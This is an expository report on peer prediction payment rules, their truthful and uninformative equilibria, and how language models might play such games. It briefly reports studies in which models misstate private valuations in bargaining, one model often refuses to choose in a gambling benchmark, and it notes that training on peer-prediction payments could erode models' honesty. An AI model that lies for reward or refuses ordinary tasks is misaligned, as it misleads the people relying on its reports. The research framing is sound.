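# Truthful and uninformative equilibria when language models play binary peer prediction games

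## The game and its equilibria

Peer prediction pays people for information that nobody can check, basing each person's pay on how their answer compares with other people's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They had product reviews, journal referees and hiring committees in mind. Economists and computer scientists have since proposed many variants, and Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*.

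Every peer prediction scheme creates a game, because what one person earns depends on what the others do. The game usually has several equilibria, or stable ways of playing it. In one, everybody reports what they saw. In others, everybody gives the same answer whatever they saw, so the buyer of the information learns nothing. Large language models can play these games too, but it is an open question which equilibrium they would reach.

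### Why anyone pays for reports that nobody can check

Suppose a company pays people a flat fee per image to label images "violent" or "not violent". It has no list of right answers to check the labels against, since it would not need the labels if it did. A labeller who ticks "not violent" every time earns as much as one who looks at the images, and finishes sooner. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) makes the same point about questionnaires, where ticking (a) throughout may be easier than choosing a truthful answer. In Lehmann's version of the argument, forming a careful opinion takes some effort, however small, and a self-interested person will not make that effort for nothing. Miller and colleagues add that reviewers may also hold back bad ratings because of kindness, fear of retaliation or a conflict of interest.

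If the truth will be known soon, the company should wait and score each report against it. Under a suitable scoring rule, people then do best by reporting their real beliefs, whatever others say, and Lehmann advises against peer comparison in such cases. Often, though, the truth is never known or is known too late to be useful for scoring. Only the patient knows which side effects they felt, a forecast for the next century can't be checked in the forecaster's lifetime, and a bankrupt firm can't pay a bonus to the employee who predicted its bankruptcy.

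The remaining option is to compare reports with one another. Two people who look at the same image tend to form the same impression, so each person's impression is evidence about the other's. Peer prediction uses this correlation to set rewards.

### Signals, strategies and equilibrium

The smallest version of the game has two players and a hidden state of the world, such as whether an image is violent. Each player receives a *private signal*, which has one of two values and is seen only by that player. Each then sends a *report*, also one of two values, which may differ from the signal. A *payment rule* turns the reports into rewards. The players report at the same time and cannot talk to each other.

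The two players also have a *common prior*, meaning that before any signals arrive, both assign the same probabilities to the states and to the signals in each state. In the theory, this prior is usually also common knowledge, so each player knows the other has it, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

A *strategy* specifies what to report after each signal. With two signals, x and y, and two possible reports, there are four deterministic strategies.

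| Strategy | Report after x | Report after y | Does the report carry information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | x | y | Yes |
| Inverted | y | x | Yes, to a reader who knows that the labels are swapped |
| Constant x | x | x | No |
| Constant y | y | y | No |

Players may also randomise. Let *p* be the chance that a player reports x after seeing x, and *q* the chance that the player reports x after seeing y. Written as (*p*, *q*), the truthful strategy is (1, 0), the inverted one is (0, 1), and the two constant ones are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call a strategy informed if the report depends on the signal, which here means that *p* and *q* differ. The constant strategies are therefore uninformed, and so is reporting by coin toss, (0.5, 0.5).

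A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can expect to earn more by changing their own strategy alone. "Bayesian" means that each player uses their signal to update their beliefs about the others before working out which report to give. (Shnayder and colleagues note that "correlated equilibrium" is the more exact term, because the signals contain no private information about a player's own payoffs, but most of the literature keeps the older name.) In a *truthful equilibrium* every player uses the truthful strategy, and in an *uninformative equilibrium* no player's report depends on their signal. An equilibrium is *strict* if any player who changes strategy alone expects to earn less. Under a flat fee, truth-telling is an equilibrium, but so is every other set of strategies, because no choice affects anybody's pay. Designers of payment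 rules want truth-telling to be a strict equilibrium.

They can achieve that without eliminating the uninformative equilibria. If every peer ignores their signal, a player's own signal does not help predict the peers' reports, so each possible report has the same expected payment whichever signal the player saw. The player therefore loses nothing by ignoring the signal too. John Nash's existence theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium when the game is restricted to strategies that ignore the signal. Since no player would gain by starting to use their signal, this is also an equilibrium of the full game, though it may involve randomising. Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that a designer who cannot verify answers can hardly ever avoid uninformative equilibria. Whether "everybody says x" and "everybody says y" are also equilibria, and how much they pay, depends on the payment rule.

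### A numerical example

There are two states, A and B, each with probability 0.5. Each player receives signal x with probability 0.2 in state A and 0.7 in state B, and otherwise receives signal y. Given the state, the two players' signals are independent. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues gave these probabilities to human players in a game about Halloween candy.

The chance that both players see x is the average over the two states:

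0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.020 + 0.245 = 0.265

The chance that both see y is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.320 + 0.045 = 0.365

That leaves 0.37 for different signals, or 0.185 for each of the two ways in which they can differ.

| | Peer sees x | Peer sees y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player sees x | 0.265 | 0.185 | 0.45 |
| Player sees y | 0.185 | 0.365 | 0.55 |

Dividing each entry in a row by the row total gives the probabilities a player should assign to the peer's signal. After x, the chance that the peer also saw x is 0.265 / 0.45 = 0.589. After y, the chance that the peer also saw y is 0.365 / 0.55 = 0.664. Before seeing a signal, the player would have put these chances at 0.45 and 0.55, so seeing either signal makes it more likely that the peer saw the same one. The two signals match with probability 0.63, while independent signals with the same frequencies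 would match with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. The difference of 0.125 is the correlation a payment rule can use, and it is not large.

A truthful report of x raises the buyer's probability of state B from 0.5 to 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.778, and a truthful report of y raises the buyer's probability of state A from 0.5 to 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727. A constant report leaves both at 0.5. If all players invert their signals, their reports are as useful as truthful ones once the buyer realises they are inverting. With this prior, the buyer could discover this given enough rounds, because x would appear in 55% of reports instead of 45%.

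In this example, both 0.589 and 0.664 are above one half, so a player's own signal is always the best guess at the peer's, which favors truth-telling. This doesn't hold in the example that Miller and colleagues use, where a good product gives a good experience with probability 0.85 and a bad product with probability 0.45. A reviewer who has had a bad experience should still expect the next reviewer to have a good one, with probability 0.54, so anybody who wanted only to match the next review would hide the bad experience.

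The two-signal game also favours truthful equilibria by simplifying what players observe. A real labeller sees a whole image rather than a single x or y, and some images are borderline. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that truthful equilibria of the two-signal game can disappear when players have finer impressions than the report lets them express. An experimenter who hands out the signals can limit them to two values.

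### Two things called herding

In this report, players are herding when the whole group settles on one constant report. In economics, the word more often refers to people following those who acted before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys models in which people act one after another and see what their predecessors did. An information cascade begins when the visible choices are such strong evidence that a person can rationally disregard their own signal.

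The numbers above can produce an information cascade if players instead guess the state in turn, see the earlier guesses, and each earn a reward for being right. The first player sees x and guesses B. The second player sees y, which on its own favours A. But the first guess revealed an x, and one x together with one y has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in state A and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in state B. The second player should therefore guess B with a confidence of 0.21 / 0.37 = 0.568, and would also have guessed B after seeing x. The third player therefore learns nothing from the second guess, faces the same problem, and also guesses B. Every later player does the same, so all the guesses are wrong if the state is A.

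In the one-shot peer prediction game, all players report at once, so they cannot copy each other. A player gives the constant answer because matching others is rewarded, or because it seems the obvious answer to converge on. The constant answer is not evidence about the state, and the players need not think it is. Miller and colleagues describe the pull towards the expected answer as "akin to" herding and cascades. The analogy is fair, but the cause is different. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish convergence driven by payoffs from learning from others.

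This matters for the evidence on language models because most of what is called herding is sequential. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations built from 13 different models recommend unfamiliar songs, one agent at a time. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, every population's recommendations moved away from what the same model chose without that information. The average shift was about nine times a human benchmark when the songs appeared in random order, and about four times when the most popular came first. The benchmark is rough because the human subjects had listened to real songs, while the models read titles and lyrics. A meta-study cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) found that people in sequential experiments tend to err the other way, following their own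 signals more often than they should. Models therefore seem prone to copying, but the song experiment cannot show whether they would converge on a constant answer without seeing earlier choices.

### A language model as a player

A language model plays the game through a prompt that describes the situation, states the private signal ("you received x"), gives as much of the payment rule as the experimenter wishes, and asks for a report. The peer may be another copy of the same model, a different model or a program. Because the signal is in the prompt, anyone can check whether the report matches it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead treats the model's own answer to a question as its private signal. This is closer to real uses, but the experimenter can no longer read the signal from the prompt.

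The reward is harder to carry over. Peer prediction theory assumes that players choose their reports only to increase their pay. Experimental economists try to make this true by paying subjects real money, but a model that reads "you will earn 1.50" receives nothing. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that, of 12 published experiments of this general type, four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six left payment out, and two did one or the other depending on the task.

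Qiu and colleagues name two routes by which a peer prediction score could shape what a model does. In the first, the score is a training reward: developers adjust the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring reports become more frequent. This can work even if the model never reads the payment rule. In the second, the reward is only described to the model, so it can work only if the model works out which report scores best and then chooses to give it. A result about one route does not carry over to the other. For example, a model might work out from a payment table that a constant answer pays best and still report its signal, because its earlier training taught it to be honest. Training the same model on the payments themselves could erode that habit.

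Described rewards influence models' choices to varying degrees. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Many of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, treated the choices as arithmetic and took the option with the higher expected value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

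How the incentive enters the prompt seems to matter. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on several kinds of strategic task. In a bargaining game, the rules subtracted a penalty from a player's score for misstating a private valuation. Once the penalty was large enough to make lying a sure loss, five of the six models almost stopped lying. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the six that does not reason at length before answering. In four other tasks, the prompt only restated a goal the model already had, and behaviour hardly changed. The tasks also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the difference in behaviour. A peer prediction payment table is more like the penalty than the restated goal, since it changes the calculation a player has to make.

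Models' choices also appear to depend on more than the stated payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal. They multiplied every penalty by the same constant, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best moves unchanged, yet rates of cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. As Han and colleagues point out, theory predicts no change only for an agent whose whole utility is the stated payoff and who is indifferent to how the numbers look. Researchers studying peer prediction would have to test these assumptions before interpreting a model's report as a best reply.

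The first question is which equilibrium, if any, language models play when each receives a private signal and a description of the payment rule. An equilibrium involves the strategies of all the players, so an answer requires knowing what a model's peers do or what the model expects them to do. The second question is whether the wording of the rule affects how the models play. Lehmann argues that incentives fail when respondents do not understand how their reports become rewards, which is a reason to explain the rule in detail. But a player who understands the rule may also notice that a constant answer pays more than the truth. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly these questions on language models, so any answer for now has to draw on theory, on human players and on how models behave in similar games.

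## Output agreement and the higher pay for a constant answer

Under *output agreement*, the simplest payment rule, a player earns 1 if their report matches a peer's report on the same task and 0 otherwise. The designer doesn't need to know the players' beliefs, and the players can immediately see how they earn money. In the ESP Game, two strangers looked at the same image online and scored points when they typed the same word for it. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, treat the game as the leading example of output agreement and say it produced labels for more than a hundred million images.

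Under this rule truth-telling can be an equilibrium. Players nevertheless earn more if they all give the same answer whatever they saw.

### The payoffs

Suppose the peer is truthful and the probabilities are those in the numerical example above. A player who sees x and reports x earns 1 whenever the peer also saw x, so the expected payment is 0.589, compared with 0.411 for reporting y. A player who sees y expects 0.664 from reporting y and 0.336 from reporting x. Truthful reporting has the higher expected payment in both cases, so it is a strict equilibrium.

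In general, whichever signal a player sees, the peer must be more likely to have seen the same signal than the other one, so Pr(peer saw x | I saw x) and Pr(peer saw y | I saw y) must both exceed one half. Frongillo and colleagues call this strong diagonalization. It is a stronger condition than correlation, and the product-review example of Miller and colleagues does not meet it.

Averaged over both signals, two truthful players match with probability 0.265 + 0.365 = 0.63. Two players who always report x always match and earn 1, as do two who always report y. In either case, neither player can gain by changing only their own report, because the reports would then never match.

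There are further equilibria in between. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, prove that every payment rule in a family for two positively correlated signals has between seven and nine equilibria. Output agreement belongs to that family here, and their formulas give it nine.

| Equilibrium | Expected payment to each player |
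|---|---|
| Everybody reports x; everybody reports y | 1 |
| Everybody is truthful; everybody inverts | 0.63 |
| Report y after y, and x after x with probability 0.85; the same with labels swapped | 0.62 |
| Report x after x, and y after y with probability 0.75; the same with labels swapped | 0.59 |
| Everybody tosses a fair coin | 0.50 |

The only equilibria that pay more than truth are the two constant ones, and they pay over half as much again.

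### How sure a player must be of the peer

An equilibrium tells a player what to do if the peer is certain to play along. A real player has doubts. Suppose that a player has seen y and thinks the peer is truthful with probability *b* and otherwise reports x every time. A report of y matches only if the peer is truthful and also saw y, which has probability 0.664*b*. A report of x matches in all other cases, with probability 1 − 0.664*b*. Truth is at least as good only if 0.664*b* is at least one half, so

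*b* ≥ 1 / (2 × 0.664) ≈ 0.75

If the player has seen x and suspects the peer of always reporting y, the same steps give

*b* ≥ 1 / (2 × 0.589) ≈ 0.85

The second bound is higher because x is weaker evidence about what the peer saw. (The two numbers also appear as probabilities in the table. A peer who reports y after y only 75% of the time leaves the player exactly as undecided as a peer who is truthful with probability 0.75.)

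The expected payments before any signal arrives show why so little doubt is enough to tip the balance.

| | Peer is truthful | Peer always reports x |
|---|---|---|
| Player is truthful | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Player always reports x | 0.45 | 1 |

A player who says x to a truthful peer earns 0.18 less than by telling the truth. If the peer always says x, a player who tells the truth earns 0.55 less than by also saying x. In many coordination games, the equilibrium with the highest payoff is also the risky one, which gives cautious players a reason to settle for a lower payoff. Output agreement gives them no such reason to tell the truth. The constant answer has the higher payoff and remains the better choice under more uncertainty about the peer, so truth-telling can be a poor choice even when it is a strict equilibrium.

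However, the bounds assume that the player can guess which constant the peer would choose. Suppose the peer is truthful with probability 0.5, always says x with probability 0.25 and always says y with probability 0.25. After the player sees y, a report of y matches with probability 0.332 + 0.25 = 0.582, compared with 0.418 for a report of x. When the two constants are equally likely, any chance of a truthful peer is enough to make truthful reporting the better choice. Truthful reporting is at risk when both players would single out the same constant, perhaps because one signal is more common or one option comes first on the page. Output agreement pays the same for both constants, so the payments don't help the players choose between them.

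### Whether truth stands out

Defenders of peer prediction can reply that truth is *focal*, meaning that it stands out to the players as the natural choice among the equilibria. Miller and colleagues give most of the premises for this argument, though for a different payment rule. They reject paying reviewers merely for agreeing. Instead, the designer uses a known prior to turn each report into a forecast of another reviewer's report, then scores the forecast. In their product-review example with a logarithmic score, a reviewer who had a bad experience expects −0.69 if she admits it and −0.75 if she hides it, provided the other reviewer is honest. Honest reporting is also simple for the reviewer. She reports what she saw and has to trust the designer to do the arithmetic, whereas a constant answer works only if people who cannot talk to each other pick the same one.

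Much of the later theory assumes that the question makes the intended answer focal, and then studies the equilibrium that follows. Waggoner and Chen describe this as standard practice. Kong and colleagues add that anyone running a real survey would have good reason to urge respondents to answer truthfully.

A constant answer can pay more under the scoring rule too. If every reviewer in the product example reports a good experience, each scores −0.34, while honest reviewers average −0.63. Jurca and Faltings (2014) state in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that with two signals and a single peer report to compare against, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a lying equilibrium that pays more. They argue that rational players could coordinate on it.

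In one example, customers report on plumbers. A good plumber satisfies a customer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.15, and 80% of plumbers are good. A customer earns $1.54 when two positive reports match, $2.62 when two negative reports match, and nothing for a mismatch. If other customers are honest, honesty earns an expected $1 more than lying after either experience, and honest customers average about $1.40. If everybody praises every plumber, each earns $1.54, and if everybody complains about every plumber, each earns $2.62. Universal complaint therefore pays the most, even though it would be false for three in four customers. It is hard to say which constant answer would stand out to customers, which favours honesty, but either one clearly pays more than honesty if everybody gives it.

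Miller and colleagues discuss ways to counter collusion. The designer can pick each reviewer's peer at random after the reports are in, watch for suspicious patterns, and call in an outside expert. With at least three players, the designer can also balance the budget by subtracting some other player's payment from each player's own. Total pay is then zero in every equilibrium, so the group can't raise its total pay by switching to a constant answer or by being honest.

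Effort gives a second reason for doubt. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that an honest grader has to read the essay, while an uninformative equilibrium usually takes less work. Graders can also agree on something they notice at a glance, such as length or formatting. If the designer does not know how the signals are distributed, no payment rule based on reports alone can distinguish such a signal from the one the designer wants, so no such rule can guarantee that truth is the best-paid equilibrium. An experimenter who gives each player a ready-made signal removes the effort of obtaining one, and so tests the effect of the higher payment more or less on its own.

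Theory cannot determine which pull is stronger. Experimenters disagree about whether the choice of equilibrium causes problems in practice, according to Shnayder and colleagues, who find the evidence that it matters compelling.

### What the players know in common

The ESP Game produced useful labels under a rule that there are theoretical reasons to distrust. Waggoner and Chen explain this success in terms of the knowledge the players use. They prove that, for any question with a single correct answer given a player's beliefs, some output agreement rule has a strict equilibrium in which both players report the answer that follows from their common knowledge. Both players can work out that answer, and each knows the other can. If one reports it, the other earns less by reporting anything else.

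When two players label a picture of a dog, "dog" is a safe report because both see the dog and can assume that the other does too. An expert who recognises a rare breed can't safely name it, because a partner who doesn't know the breed will not type its name. Waggoner and Chen turn this into an impossibility proof. If one player is informed and the peers have no private information at all, the peers' reports cannot vary with what the informed player knows, so the same report pays best whatever that player has seen. No rule can then make the informed player strictly prefer the truth unless the designer tailors the payments to the players' information or assumes something about it.

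The equilibrium in the theorem makes output agreement useful for labelling dogs, but it is uninformative in the two-signal game. Every combination of signals is possible in this game, so a player who sees x can't rule out that the peer saw y. Neither signal is therefore common knowledge, and the players share only the prior. If the question is which signal is more common, the answer from common knowledge is y, with probability 0.55, and both players give it whatever they see. Truthful reporting is also an equilibrium, but only because the example satisfies the condition on both signals.

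Careful reasoning about the peer can make things worse. Waggoner and Chen construct a case with three states, which have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A hidden value is red in the first state and blue in the other two (they use symbols instead of colours). Player 1 learns only whether the first state holds, and player 2 learns only whether the third does. Each must name the more likely colour and earns 1 if their answers match.

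1. Player 2, if truthful, says blue in the third state. Otherwise the first state is likelier than the second, by 0.53 to 0.47, and player 2 says red.
2. Player 1 knows this. When the first state does not hold, the second has probability 0.58, and in the second state player 2 will say red. Player 1 should therefore say red too, despite knowing that the value is blue.
3. Player 1 now says red in every state, so player 2 should do the same.

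In the third state both players know that the value is blue, and both say red. On common knowledge alone, blue has probability 0.60 and is the better answer, so the players do not reach the equilibrium of the theorem either. Waggoner and Chen say they are not describing how people play, but the example shows that a player who starts from the truth and thinks further ahead may end up giving a constant answer without looking for the highest payment. Whether this happens depends on the kind of question. When players report an average on a numerical scale, and a suitable rule pays them for closeness, the same chain of reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer.

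### Changing the payments to favour truth

Jurca and Faltings try to remove the higher pay for constant answers by scoring each report against at least four others and paying most for matching all but one of them. Constant reports miss this top payment because they are always unanimous, which honest reports rarely are, since even excellent products disappoint somebody. Jurca and Faltings use a computer to search for payments that meet these conditions. They leave out randomised strategies, which they consider too complicated to be likely in practice.

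Kong and colleagues also cover the randomising strategies. They use "focal" in their own sense, to mean an equilibrium that pays strictly more than every other. Their method has two steps.

The first step is to pay different amounts for different matches, which makes truth the best-paid equilibrium apart from the two constant ones. In the numerical example, y is the more common signal, so truthful players match more often on y and inverting players match more often on x. Suppose a match on y still earns 1 but a match on x earns only 0.9. Truthful players then expect 0.365 + 0.9 × 0.265 = 0.604, and inverting players expect 0.265 + 0.9 × 0.365 = 0.594. The second-best-paid of the non-constant equilibria, in which players are truthful after y and occasionally say y after x, earns 0.598. Truth's lead is therefore tiny, and players still earn more by always answering x (0.9) or always answering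 y (1).

In the second step, the designer fines a player whenever all the other players give the same report. A player's own report doesn't affect the fine, so incentives don't change and every equilibrium survives. Players who all give a constant answer always pay the fine, while truthful players pay it only when all the others happen to see the same signal, which becomes rare as the group grows. With the payments above, Kong and colleagues' condition requires 18 players. The other 17 then all see the same signal about 1.2% of the time. After a fine of 0.43, always answering y earns 0.57 and truthful reporting earns just under 0.60 on average.

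The price is considerable:

- The designer must know the prior, in order to set the payments and the fine.
- One signal must be more common than the other. If they are equally common, inverting players earn exactly as much as truthful ones.
- The group must be large enough. Kong and colleagues work out a less favourable prior, in which the chance of one signal lies anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and find that 30 players are enough. With two players the method cannot work, because a single peer is always unanimous and everybody pays the fine whatever they do.

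The method also does not make truthful reporting less risky. A player pays the fine regardless of their own report, so a player who expects the others to say y should still say y. In the numerical example, the lower payment for matching on x even raises the confidence a player needs to report truthfully after seeing x, from 0.85 to 0.89. The design helps if players look for the best-paid equilibrium and expect one another to do so, but it does little for a player who is unsure what the peer will do.

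Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, present the Disagreement Mechanism, which doesn't require a known prior and still asks only one question. Under this rule, truth-telling pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, except some that only relabel the signals. With two signals, relabelling means that every player reports the opposite of what they saw. No rule of this kind can make truth-telling pay strictly more than this inverted equilibrium, because a designer who doesn't know the prior can't tell swapped labels from honest ones.

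### When the signal is richer than the report

All of this assumes that a player sees exactly x or y. A language model that reads a passage and answers yes or no to whether it is persuasive has much more information than that.

Frongillo and colleagues represent the impression as a number. In their main example, it is the sum of a component shared by all players and private noise, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The designer announces a threshold, and players should say yes if their impression is above it. Saying yes when the impression is above some threshold is called a *threshold strategy*, and following the announced threshold is the model's equivalent of telling the truth.

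Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Under output agreement, a player whose impression is just above the threshold does better to say no. Half of the variation in impressions is noise, so a player should expect the peer's impression to be only half as far from zero as their own. A player at 0.11 expects the peer to be at about 0.055, which is below the threshold, and the chance that the peer says yes is 0.48. This problem is not visible from the yes and no reports alone, because they combine clear and borderline cases. The average probability that the peer is on the same side of the threshold is above one half, at 0.64 for players above it and 0.69 for players below it.

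The same is true of everyone between 0.1 and 0.2, about 3% of players. A player at 0.3 expects the peer to be at 0.15 and should still say yes. So at first, only a few borderline players gain by misreporting, and they gain little.

But their misreports move the threshold. Once everybody below 0.2 says no, players between 0.2 and 0.4 are in the same position as the first group, and after them players between 0.4 and 0.8. Frongillo and colleagues assume that only some players adjust at a time, so the threshold moves more gradually, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.13 and then to 0.16. Everybody still ends up saying no to everything. If the threshold starts below zero, it moves the other way until everybody says yes.

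A threshold is an equilibrium only if a player whose impression falls exactly on it thinks the peer is equally likely to be on either side. In this example, that is true only at zero. This equilibrium is unstable, because any small error in setting the threshold starts the drift. The two constant answers are stable. Frongillo and colleagues find the same pattern when they skew the distribution, although the equilibrium threshold moves. Distributions with several peaks can have stable thresholds in the middle.

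The threshold drifts more slowly when the players' impressions agree more closely. If the correlation between impressions is 0.9 instead of 0.5, only players with impressions between 0.1 and 0.111 gain by misreporting at first. Two copies of one language model reading the same passage might agree at least that closely, so they would have less reason to misreport, but the threshold would still drift in the same direction. It drifts only if players adjust, either over many rounds or by thinking several steps ahead. A model that answers once and reasons no further than its own impression would stay at the announced threshold.

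Miller and colleagues show that a designer who knows more can choose the cut-off points and the payments together so that honest coarse reports form an equilibrium. Their result assumes only two types of product and a scale on which higher impressions are always stronger evidence of quality, and they leave more complicated cases open. The alternative is to change what counts as agreement. The Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism does this by subtracting agreement between reports on different tasks. In the normal example, it makes the threshold at zero stable and the constant answers unstable.

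## Dasgupta–Ghosh and correlated agreement payments

Two players who always say x agree every time, whether the designer compares their reports on the same task or on different tasks. Truthful players agree more often on the same task than across tasks, because only reports on the same task depend on the same hidden state. Dasgupta and Ghosh built a payment rule on this difference in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). They had in mind workers who screen images for adult content and students who grade one another's homework. The designer doesn't need to know the prior, but each player must answer at least two similar tasks.

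### A bonus task and two penalty tasks

The smallest version has two players and three tasks. Both players answer task 1, the *bonus task*. Only the player answers task 2 and only the peer answers task 3, and these are the *penalty tasks*. Every task has its own hidden state and its own signals, with the same probabilities as in the numerical example. Neither player knows which of their two tasks is the shared one. Once the reports are in, the designer works out the payment in two steps:

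1. Add 1 if the two reports on task 1 match.
2. Subtract 1 if the player's report on task 2 matches the peer's report on task 3.

Suppose the player reports x on task 1 and y on task 2, while the peer reports x on both task 1 and task 3. The reports on task 1 match and the other two don't, so the payment is 1. If the peer had reported y on task 3, the payment would be 0. The lowest possible payment is −1, so a designer can avoid negative payments by adding 1 to every payment.

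| Strategies | Match on the bonus task | Match across the penalty tasks | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.63 | 0.505 | 0.125 |
| Both invert | 0.63 | 0.505 | 0.125 |
| Both always report x, or both always y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One truthful, one always reports x | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| One truthful, one inverts | 0.37 | 0.495 | −0.125 |

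The subtraction removes the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.505 for truthful players, leaving 0.125, and all of the agreement for players who always give the same answer, leaving 0.

A player can also work out the best report one task at a time. Each report is as likely to count towards the bonus as towards the penalty, so a report of x is worth giving if the peer is more likely to say x on this task than on another. If the peer is truthful, a player who has seen x expects the peer to say x with probability 0.589 on this task and 0.45 on another. A player who has seen y expects the peer to say y with probability 0.664 on this task and 0.55 on another, so the truthful report is better in both cases.

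This condition is easier to satisfy than the one under output agreement, where the chance that the peer saw the same signal must exceed one half. In the product-review example of Miller and colleagues, a reviewer who only wanted to match would hide a bad experience, because the chance that the next reviewer complains about the same product is only 0.46. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule she should complain, because 0.46 exceeds the 0.35 chance that a reviewer complains about a different product.

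With more than three tasks, Dasgupta and Ghosh require each report to count as much in penalties as in bonuses. If reports counted for less in penalties, workers might gain by tossing a coin, and if they counted for more, by reversing their answers. The three-task version guards against both strategies by hiding which task is shared.

### Best replies and the remaining equilibria

Write the player's strategy as (*p*, *q*) again, the chances of reporting x after seeing x and after seeing y, and the peer's as (*p′*, *q′*). If each player uses one strategy on both of their tasks, the expected payment is

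0.125 × (*p* − *q*) × (*p′* − *q′*)

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof, the expected payment is twice the covariance of the two reports. That covariance equals the covariance of the signals, which is 0.0625, multiplied by one factor for each player. A player's factor is the chance of reporting 1 after signal 1 minus the chance of reporting 1 after signal 0. It is 1 for truth, −1 for inversion and 0 for any strategy that ignores the signal.

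If the peer always gives the same answer, *p′* − *q′* is 0 and every strategy earns 0. If the player thinks the peer is truthful with probability *t*, inverts with probability *v*, and otherwise gives some constant answer, then truth earns 0.125 × (*t* − *v*), inversion earns the negative of that, and a constant answer earns 0. Truth is the best reply whenever the peer is more likely to be truthful than to invert. Under output agreement, a player who thought the peer might give a particular constant answer had to be 75% or 85% sure of a truthful peer for truth to be the best reply. Here, any chance of a truthful peer is enough if the player rules out inversion.

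The gain from honesty shrinks as the peer becomes less likely to be truthful, though. If the peer is truthful with probability 0.01, truth earns 0.00125 more than a constant answer. A player might reasonably ignore that gain, and it would not justify any real effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh deal with effort by multiplying all payments by a large enough factor. This works when the other players are truthful, but when they ignore their signals, the expected payment is zero whatever the factor.

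The formula leaves three kinds of equilibrium: both players are truthful, both invert their signals, or both ignore them. It removes the partly truthful equilibria that exist under output agreement. Truth and inversion are strict equilibria, but the constant profile is only a weak one, since a player who deviates alone neither gains nor loses. A slight preference for honesty would therefore move players towards truth, while a slight preference for the simpler answer would keep them giving constant answers. Real workers prefer the simpler answer if looking at the task takes effort.

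Dasgupta and Ghosh also show how to break the tie. If there is any chance that the peer is a trusted person who reports truthfully, such as a teaching assistant, then ignoring the signal is no longer an equilibrium. The designer doesn't need to know which players are trusted. Under a rule that only rewards agreement, the designer would have to identify them and pay extra for matching them, with a larger bonus the rarer they were. In an experiment with language models, a program that always reports its signal could take the trusted person's place.

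The inverted equilibrium is harder to remove. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that players would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing over truthful reporting. Trusted reporters make it less attractive. If one peer in ten is trusted, the players who invert earn 0.125 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.10, compared with 0.125 if everybody is truthful. But inverting remains the best reply to other players who invert until half of the peers are trusted. Inversion does much less damage than a constant answer if the buyer notices that the labels are swapped.

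### From agreement to correlated agreement

The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule counts two reports as agreeing only if they are the same. Shnayder and colleagues let the signals determine what counts as agreement. For each pair of signals, the designer takes the probability that two players see that pair on the same task and subtracts the probability that they would see it on two different tasks, which is the product of the separate probabilities. Shnayder and colleagues call the resulting table the delta matrix. In the numerical example it is:

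| | Peer sees x | Peer sees y |
|---|---|---|
| Player sees x | 0.265 − 0.2025 = 0.0625 | 0.185 − 0.2475 = −0.0625 |
| Player sees y | 0.185 − 0.2475 = −0.0625 | 0.365 − 0.3025 = 0.0625 |

A positive entry means that the pair of reports occurs on the same task more often than it would by chance. The *correlated agreement mechanism* scores such a pair 1 and every other pair 0. The payment is the score of the two reports on the bonus task minus that of the two reports on the penalty tasks.

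The positive entries in this table are the two in which the players see the same signal, so the score is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, which is the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. The same is true for any two positively correlated signals, because every row and column of the matrix adds up to zero, so one entry determines the other three.

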